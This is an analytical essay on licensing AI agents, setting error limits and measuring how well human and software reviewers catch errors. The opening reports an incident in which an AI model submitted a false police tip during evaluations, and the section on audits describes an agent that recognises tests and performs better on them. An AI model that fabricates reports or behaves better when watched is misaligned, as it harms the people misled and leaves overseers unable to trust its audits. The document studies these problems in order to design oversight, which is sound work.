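The other case occurred in July 2026, when Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, October 2026). The tip had been marked as spam. Anthropic described this and similar incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) and suspended live internet access for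 all its internal evaluations.

A rule requiring companies to report incidents within, say, three days of discovering them would not have made anyone notice the problem sooner. For that, the company would also have needed a duty to look for problems, for example by checking every form its agents submit to outside websites within a day of submission. If a fault causes one false submission a week, there will usually be only one if the fault is found within a day, but about nine if it is found after two months.

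A licence that covered only paying customers would not have applied to the incident, which arose in the company's evaluations and internal use. The rules should therefore apply whenever an agent can affect outsiders, including during tests. A suspension should be no wider than the fault. If the cause was a test that gave the model unrestricted internet access, stopping such tests would be enough, but if the model itself tended to invent reports, every deployer using it for similar work would need to know.

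### How quickly to suspend

A board may allow many injuries if it waits for proof before suspending an agent, but it will suspend good agents if it reacts to every error. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 renewals a month and averages one serious error a month. If errors are independent and the board suspends the agent whenever it makes three or more in a month, the agent has a 63% chance of being suspended within a year even though its performance hasn't changed. If the board waits for five, the chance falls to 4%. If a faulty update then raises the error rate tenfold, the agent has a 97% chance of reaching five errors in the first month.

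Some events, such as a falsified record or a prescription for a forbidden drug, justify suspension after a single case because the fault may be present in every copy of the agent. A board can lift the suspension once the developer has found the cause.

A board could suspend an agent's licence without switching the agent off. Medical tribunals can impose conditions on a doctor's practice, and a board could similarly require the agent's output to be reviewed before release again, so that patients still get their medicine. The board should withdraw the licence completely if the developer can't explain or fix a serious fault, if performance stays below the threshold, or if the company conceals incidents. A company that conceals incidents is unfit to hold a licence even if its agent is accurate.

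### Objections to licensing

Licensing can protect the people who already do the work from competition. In North Carolina, a dental board made up mostly of practising dentists ordered teeth-whitening businesses run by non-dentists, which charged less, to stop. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the board was not immune from competition law, because the state had not actively supervised it. In 2026 the American Medical Association adopted a policy against autonomous or semi-autonomous AI as a substitute for physicians' work, according to Fierce Healthcare's *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage*. Physicians may be right about safety, but like the dentists, they also stand to lose income.

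A numerical threshold published in advance protects against this better than Cicero's two-thirds vote. A board that has promised to license any agent with fewer than a stated number of serious errors can't easily reject one because its members dislike the competition. The board could still tighten the threshold when evidence of harm appears.

Licensing can also benefit large AI companies, because they can spread its fixed costs over more patients. If exams and supervised trials cost $500,000, a company handling a million prescription renewals pays 50 cents for each, while one handling 20,000 pays $25, far more than the $4 Doctronic charges. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access and discourage investment. Shared exams and fees that rise with the number of patients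 would reduce small companies' disadvantage, although each company would still have to pay for enough reviewed cases to show that its agent is safe.

It is harder to ensure that boards would have the necessary expertise. Doctors can judge a renewal but may not know how to test software, and Utah's AI office had the opposite weakness when none of its five specialists was a doctor. Cicero's board would have four clinicians, one member of the public and four others from a list of fields that includes AI, ethics and healthcare administration, so all four could be administrators. Bressman and colleagues' accredited centres are more promising because hospitals with experience of AI would run the trials and the board would judge the results.

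States are already taking different approaches to health AI. Tanner reports that legislators introduced more than 280 health AI bills in the first half of 2026, and that 33 had become law in 22 states by the end of July. Bergman wants Congress to set a binding federal standard of competence and leave matters such as scope of practice and supervision to the states. He told Penn LDI that this requires a statute, because a president can't override state law by executive order alone.

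Until Congress acts, states could recognise one another's licences, as the Cicero bill proposes. The bill lets a state refuse if the licensing state's rules protect patients materially less, but officials would have to investigate that each time, and companies would have a reason to apply first in the most lenient state. Sharing evidence would be less risky. If 50 states each reviewed 250 renewals by the same version of an agent and none found a serious error, each state alone could rule out only an error rate above 1.2%, but by pooling their results they could rule out a rate above 0.024%, provided that they all defined serious errors in the same way.

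A licence for one version of an agent may not suit the next. An annual test is too infrequent if the developer changes the model every month, but a full supervised trial for each small correction would discourage developers from fixing faults. Lenz mentions an existing FDA tool that could help, the predetermined change control plan, in which a developer sets out in advance which changes it will make and how it will test them. A correction to the wording of a question might then need only a short test, while a new underlying model would need a new licence. The developer should also keep the last licensed version ready to run, so that clinics can go back to it the same day if a board suspends the new one.

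## How could an error limit and a level of checking be set for a given job?

A licensing board that promises to approve any agent whose error rate is below a published limit has to choose that limit first. It also needs a second, lower limit to decide how much checking an approved agent should get. Above the first limit, an agent should not do the job at all, because even a person who checks every case will miss some of the errors. Between the two limits, the agent may work, but someone should review each decision before it is released. Below the second limit, reviewing every case costs more than it saves, so checking a sample is enough.

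### Choosing a failure rate in public

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a two-stage procedure. First, a public authority sets the highest failure rate it will accept for a given use of AI, and the range of conditions in which the system must meet that limit. The developer then runs a statistical test that gives an upper bound on the system's true failure rate. The system gets a certificate only if that bound is no higher than the authority's limit, and the developer must repeat the test after any material update.

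Levy and Perl use aviation as their precedent. A safety-critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours of operation. Experts argued about that number for decades and the industry committed to it publicly, but it did not come from an engineering calculation. Speed limits are a more familiar example, since society tolerates the accidents that still happen below the limit because people want to get around. Levy and Perl want authorities to make this kind of choice openly for AI, so that the people affected can contest it. At present, developers often make it silently when they decide a product is ready.

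Aviation also shows how a failure limit can miss a danger. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after flight control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The software did what its designers had specified, but the design was dangerous. An agent could likewise stay within its error limit and still be dangerous if the limit covers the wrong kinds of failure.

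Also, no one could show by testing that an agent meets the aviation figure. Showing this with 99% confidence would take about 4.6 billion cases without a failure, or 46,000 years of work for an agent that renews 100,000 prescriptions a year.

The test Levy and Perl recommend suits image recognition better than agents. The tester takes an input that the system classifies correctly, makes many slightly altered copies, and records the system's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer for each copy. If these scores follow a bell curve, the tester can calculate how often a small change would cause an error. When the changes are typing mistakes in a language model's input, the scores often don't follow a bell curve, so the formal guarantee fails. The estimates can still be good, and in one check they were within 0.2 percentage points of the true values.

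But the test only measures whether correct answers stay correct after small changes. An agent that renews a drug for every patient with failing kidneys would be wrong every time, yet its answer would stay the same however the patients described their symptoms. A board could keep the two stages but replace this test with a count of serious errors on realistic cases.

The main objection to the first stage is that most jobs have no agreed failure rate. Levy and Perl concede this for work that people used to do by instinct, such as emergency response and acute clinical triage, which also has no accident record. They reply that agreement has to come from public deliberation, which no major jurisdiction has started. Until one does, a published number may mostly reflect the interests of whoever proposed it, whether a company that wants a lenient limit or a profession that wants a strict one.

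This is a good reason to treat early limits as provisional, but not to go without them. If no limit is published, somebody still decides when an agent is good enough, and the public can't see what error rate they accepted. Where the harm is mostly financial, calculating the costs can also narrow the range of reasonable limits. This helps less where errors kill people, because the result depends on the price someone puts on a life.

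### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices. A serious error, such as paying the wrong supplier, costs $2,500 on average. A clerk can check a payment for $5 and catches 80% of serious errors. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

Checking every payment before release is worthwhile if

error rate × catch rate × average harm > cost of a check.

This is the Hand formula from negligence law, applied to one precaution. The left side is the rate of serious errors times $2,000, so checking every payment is worth its cost when the agent makes a serious error in more than 0.25% of payments, or one in 400. Below that rate, the clerk should check a sample instead.

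The error rate at which the company should stop using the agent depends on how many errors the clerk misses. Suppose the agent saves $20 per payment compared with a bookkeeper, after allowing for the bookkeeper's mistakes but before counting the agent's. Checking a payment costs $5. If the agent's error rate is 3%, the errors the clerk misses cost an average of $15 per payment (3% × 20% × $2,500), which cancels the rest of the saving. So the agent can work with sample checks if its error rate is below 0.25%, and with a check on every payment if the rate is between 0.25% and 3%. Above 3%, the bookkeeper should do the job. An authority could start with a public limit of 3% and tighten it if the people who bear the losses aren't the ones who save the money.

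If the clerk catches only 40% of errors, checking every payment isn't worth its cost until the error rate reaches 0.5%, and the company should stop using the agent at 1%. A careless reviewer therefore makes checking less worthwhile and the agent less usable. Below a catch rate of 25%, checking every payment is never the best choice in this example, so the company should either use the agent without checks or not use it.

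Rare catastrophes can greatly lower the error rate above which checking is worth its cost. If one serious error in 1,000 sends $5 million to a fraudster, the average harm per serious error triples to about $7,500, and checking saves money when more than 0.083% of payments, or one in 1,200, contain a serious error. A company that estimated the harm from its first 200 serious errors would have an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of having seen no such loss, and would then set its threshold three times too high. A spending cap costs less than checking every payment. If the agent needs the clerk's approval to pay more than $10,000, the clerk can prevent most of the extra loss by checking only the few large payments.

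Harm to other people also lowers the error limit. If each wrong payment also costs suppliers $7,500, the average harm is $10,000 and the limit falls to 0.0625%, or one in 1,600.

The cost of a check includes the cost of good decisions that the reviewer wrongly blocks. If the clerk stops 1% of correct payments and each delay costs $100, the total cost of a check is about $6, which raises the threshold to 0.3%. Some checks take much longer than checking an invoice. *For the record*, a review of AI tools that draft clinical notes from conversations, cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each note. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* describes a pilot in which 5.3% of 356 such notes contained an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. If editing a note costs $15 and catches 80% of these errors, it saves money whenever a serious error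 costs more than about $350.

The rule treats the catch rate as fixed, although reviewers can look for longer or shorter. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models this choice. In one example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, but 600 minutes to deal with if it escapes. Checking saves time overall when more than 0.85% of drafts contain an error (5 ÷ (600 − 10)). Above that line, a reviewer who knows the error rate and checks for the ideal time lets errors through in 0.85% of drafts, whether the AI system gets 2% or 20% wrong. The better system needs less checking, so the work is faster but no safer. This result is only approximate under other assumptions about how people find errors.

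Lijo also calculates what happens if the reviewer believes the error rate is ten times lower than it is. The reviewer saves about 12 minutes per draft, but the errors that escape take so much time to deal with later that the total loss is 33.5 minutes per draft. In an experiment with an AI model as the reviewer, this kind of false reassurance made it check seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. People may respond less drastically, but a deployer that understates its agent's error rate gives reviewers a reason to check too little.

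### How many errors reviewers catch

The 80% catch rate in the invoice example is plausible for an alert reviewer with a simple task. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (2025), Lester, Rowell and colleagues had 30 pharmacists compare photographs of filled medicine bottles with pictures of the correct pills. Each pharmacist judged 100 bottles alone and 100 with AI advice.

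Pharmacists working alone rejected 81.2% of the wrongly filled bottles. When the AI wrongly approved a bottle, pharmacists who saw only its result on whether the pills matched caught 23 of 30 errors (76.7%), and those who also saw its level of certainty caught 25 of 30 (83.3%). Each pharmacist saw just two such bottles, and the difference between the scores is only two decisions. The researchers also made the AI's advice wrong 21% of the time, although the underlying model is more than 98% accurate, so the pharmacists had far more reason to stay alert than they would at work.

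Physicians seem to do worse on diagnoses, where they can't just compare two pictures. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half the physicians. About 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

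The physicians who received flawed advice got the main diagnosis right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the physicians were right in about 62% of those cases. Some of them never looked at the advice, so this figure only approximates how often physicians catch errors in it.

Errors that an AI model makes by itself may be harder to spot than planted ones. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in the 48 decisions where the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their correct answer 64.6% of the time.

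Physicians kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 decisions when they thought a cited source supported the AI's wrong one, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support. The researchers didn't assign convincing sources at random, so the errors with apparent support may have been more plausible. Either way, a reviewer who checks only that a citation looks relevant may approve the most persuasive errors. The overall rate of 64.6% leaves out cases in which the physician was wrong from the start, so physicians probably caught a smaller share of all the AI's errors.

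Human review can work well when errors are common and easy to see. *For the record* cites research in which review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an AI draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed the false entry, and the one who left it in was the least experienced.

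### Workload and long runs of correct output

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research on human attention which found that people watching for a problem miss a larger share of cases as the problem gets rarer and the watching goes on. A more accurate agent can therefore make its reviewers worse at catching errors. For example, if an agent's error rate falls from 2% to 0.5% but the reviewer's catch rate falls from 80% to 40%, the share of decisions that are wrong after review falls only from 0.4% to 0.3%.

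*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Because every reader saw the ten correct suggestions first, the experiment can't show how much of the drop they caused. It does show that ten correct suggestions aren't enough to establish that a system deserves trust. Testers in Anthropic's coding experiment likewise became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as a session went on.

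Workload probably matters too, but measurements are harder to find. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) explains that overload, fatigue or monotony can make attention fail. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust* also lists workload and fatigue among the causes of pharmacists' errors. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* states that reviewers do worse under real working pressure, but does not test this.

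Lijo's model gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. If an error takes one minute to find on average, a reviewer who spends two minutes on each case catches 86% of errors, and one who has only 30 seconds catches 39%. A deployer that doubles its reviewers' caseload will therefore probably need a new estimate of their catch rate.

Reviewers may also leave part of the work unchecked. Clinicians surveyed in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* said they verified an average of 70% of the text that AI drafted for them. If they catch 80% of the errors in the text they verify and none elsewhere, they catch 56% of errors overall, though the figure could be higher if they skip mostly safe passages. Respondents who trusted the tools more checked less, and those who had seen errors checked more.

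A deployer can measure the catch rate by mixing known errors into the reviewers' queue, much as airport security systems show screeners fake weapons on their X-ray images. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 71% and 87%. Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert, because they see errors more often. The deployer has to include subtle errors as well as obvious ones, and make sure that no planted error reaches a customer.

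### Letting software check first

Software checkers don't become less attentive after a hundred correct cases. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested two kinds of checker on records of clinical AI agents' actions, with faults deliberately inserted. A program with fixed rules detected 71% of the faults, a majority vote of AI models detected 87%, and the two together detected 97%. If they had missed faults independently of each other, they would have caught 96% together, so the combination worked about as well as one could hope.

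The same study shows why a checker should look at how an agent reached its decision. The original grading program accepted all 38 records in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. Among 587 unaltered runs that this program had passed, the rule-based checker flagged nine in which the agent correctly ordered nothing but had never looked up the test result that would justify that decision. Similarly, an agent that renews a heart drug without checking the patient's kidney function may be right most of the time.

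AI checkers are bad at noticing missing information. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer found 71 and all the reviewers together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight ways of using AI models to compare clinical notes with transcripts of the consultations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling a correct note from one with added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when the flawed note left something out.

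Making the model list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note helped. The better of two such methods caught 36.9% of the notes that had omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. Fox and colleagues also cite an experiment in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so human reviewers may be most useful for finding omissions.

That may not hold in law. Williams (2026) argues in *From Process to Evidence* that a lawyer has to repeat the research to find a precedent missing from a draft, because nothing in the draft points to it.

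A cheap automated check can change whether a human check is worth its cost. Suppose an automated check of the invoice agent's payments costs two cents per payment and catches 90% of serious errors. It is worth its cost if the agent makes at least one serious error in about 110,000 payments. If the agent makes serious errors in 1% of payments, only 0.1% still contain one when they reach the clerk, which is below the 0.25% at which a $5 human check is worth its cost. The clerk could then concentrate on payments with missing information, provided that the deployer has measured the software's catch rate on real errors and its false alarms are rare.

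### Alarms and expiry dates

An approved agent may get worse or start to receive harder cases. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) therefore treats approval as a claim, made with a stated level of confidence, that a fixed version of an agent fails less often than a stated limit on a declared mix of cases until a stated date. If an alarm goes off, someone changes the agent, or the date passes, the approval lapses and a fallback, such as a physician, takes over the cases. In the main example, the limit is 5%, auditors examine 400 cases, and the agent passes if it fails at most 11 of them.

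One way for deployers to cheat such an audit is to declare an easier mix of cases than the agent handles. In deVadoss's simulations, this raised the average chance of passing from about 2% to 48%. The proposed remedy is to compare the declared mix with the actual cases and charge the deployer for the difference.

An agent might also recognise a test and perform better on it. If an agent normally fails in 6% of cases, but recognises every test and avoids 60% of those failures when tested, it passes 74% of the time. deVadoss would have auditors choose real cases at random, secretly lock in their choice beforehand, and examine the outcomes later. The agent then can't tell which cases count, so its chance of passing falls to 0.2%.

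After approval, the deployer keeps reviewing a sample of decisions and needs a rule for when to stop the agent. One rule uses a running score that starts at 1. If the error limit is 5% and the rule is meant to detect a rise to 20%, each error multiplies the score by 4 (20% ÷ 5%), and each correct decision multiplies it by about 0.84 (80% ÷ 95%). The deployer suspends the agent when the score reaches 20. Three errors in a row at the start are enough, because 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. If the true error rate stays at or below 5%, the chance of ever suspending the agent by mistake is at most one in 20, however long monitoring lasts.

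Such alarms detect sudden failures much better than gradual ones. At an error rate of 8%, the score in this example tends to shrink, because the correct decisions lower it more than the errors raise it. deVadoss found the same weakness with a more elaborate alarm. When the simulated failure rate jumped from 2% to 20%, the alarm always went off, after 55 cases on average. When the rate rose only to 8%, the alarm went off within 1,000 cases in 45% of runs.

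Those are reviewed cases, so if the deployer reviews one decision in 20, an alarm after 55 reviews comes when the agent has already made about 1,100 decisions and 220 errors. Expiry dates help with slow deterioration, because the agent has to pass a full audit again even if no alarm has gone off. deVadoss suggests that using an agent after its approval has expired should count as a breach of the standard of care. Similarly, a standard airworthiness certificate is valid only while the owner maintains the aircraft according to the rules.

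An average error rate can hide a small group that the agent serves badly. Suppose an agent fails in 15% of cases from a group that makes up 1% of the total, and in 2% of the rest. It has an 85% chance of passing the 400-case audit. A separate guarantee for this group requires 312 of its cases, and deVadoss calculates that a random sample would need 31,200 cases to include that many. But if the deployer's records show who belongs to the group, as they would for patients on blood thinners, auditors can pick the 312 cases directly.

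A regulator that counts only the agent's errors will think every suspension is an improvement, even if the human fallback is slow and expensive. If the agent fails in 20% of cases and the fallback in 1%, suspending the agent prevents 0.19 failures per case. If each failure costs $2,500, this saves $475 per case, so suspension is worthwhile only if the fallback adds less than $475 to the cost of each case. All of deVadoss's results come from simulations without any real AI system, and they assume that someone independent can judge whether each sampled decision was right.

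### Three jobs

The table below applies the two calculations from the invoice example to three jobs. The legal job has two columns because, as Williams notes, the acceptable rate of invented citations is different for an exploratory memo than for a brief filed with a court. The agent's value is what it saves per case compared with the next best option, before counting its errors or the cost of checking.

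| | Buying for a user | Legal memo | Filed brief | Renewing a prescription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious error | An unwanted purchase with no refund | A false or missing precedent that changes the lawyer's advice | A false or missing precedent in a document filed with the court | A wrong renewal or refusal that could injure the patient |
| Average harm (illustrative) | $200 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
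| Agent's value per case (illustrative) | $5 | $200 | $600 | $30 |
| Cost of a check (illustrative) | $0.50 | $100 | $400 | $10 |
| Catch rate (illustrative) | 70% | 80% | 90% | 60% |
| **Bar the agent above (illustrative)** | **7.5%** | **10%** | **4%** | **0.1%** |
| **Check every case above (illustrative)** | **0.36%** | **2.5%** | **0.89%** | **0.033%** |
| Check before release | The user confirms the item, date, price and terms | A lawyer looks up the precedents that the advice depends on | A lawyer verifies every citation and quotation, and searches for missing precedents | A physician reviews the request with recent blood tests |
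| Escalate if | The price exceeds a cap, or the purchase commits the user to further payments | Precedents conflict, or the agent finds none | A citation can't be found, or a quotation doesn't match its source | The patient reports bleeding, a required test is missing, or a hospital has changed the treatment |

The user is usually the cheapest reviewer of purchases, and can quickly spot a wrong date or price. But if a mistake costs only $20, as with a booking that is easy to cancel, the checking line rises to 3.6%. An agent could make such bookings alone and ask only before purchases that the user can't undo.

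A serious error in the brief costs ten times as much as one in the memo, but the limit above which the agent is barred is only two and a half times as strict, because the lawyer checks the brief more thoroughly. If the lawyer caught 80% of errors in the brief instead of 90%, the brief's limit would fall from 4% to 2%. These catch rates are guesses, because Williams found no research that measures how often lawyers notice errors in AI drafts.

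The law may also require a check when the calculation does not. New York's court system has a model rule, which individual judges may adopt, requiring whoever signs a filing to carefully review any AI-assisted content. Where the rule applies, a lawyer has to check every brief even if the agent's error rate is far below 0.89%.

Software can help check citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations, and tested AI models on 1,300 excerpts from briefs in which they had planted errors. The best performer, GPT-5, found 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that are correct, was only 55%, implying that about six in ten alarms were false. Newer models may well do better. False alarms about citations are fairly quick to check, because a lawyer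 can look up the case.

The 0.1% limit for prescription renewals would also bar the English family doctors in Avery and colleagues' study, whose rate of severe errors was about 0.18%. This is probably because the $50,000 average is too high, since many severe errors never injure anyone. If only one in ten causes a $50,000 injury and the rest cause no harm, the average is $5,000 and both limits rise tenfold.

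The estimate of harm therefore matters as much as the agent's measured error rate, and a deployer can improve it by tracking what happens to patients after confirmed errors. The estimate also determines how long physicians have to keep checking. At an average harm of $50,000, they would need to review about 9,000 renewals without finding a serious error before they could stop checking every one, compared with about 900 at an average harm of $5,000.
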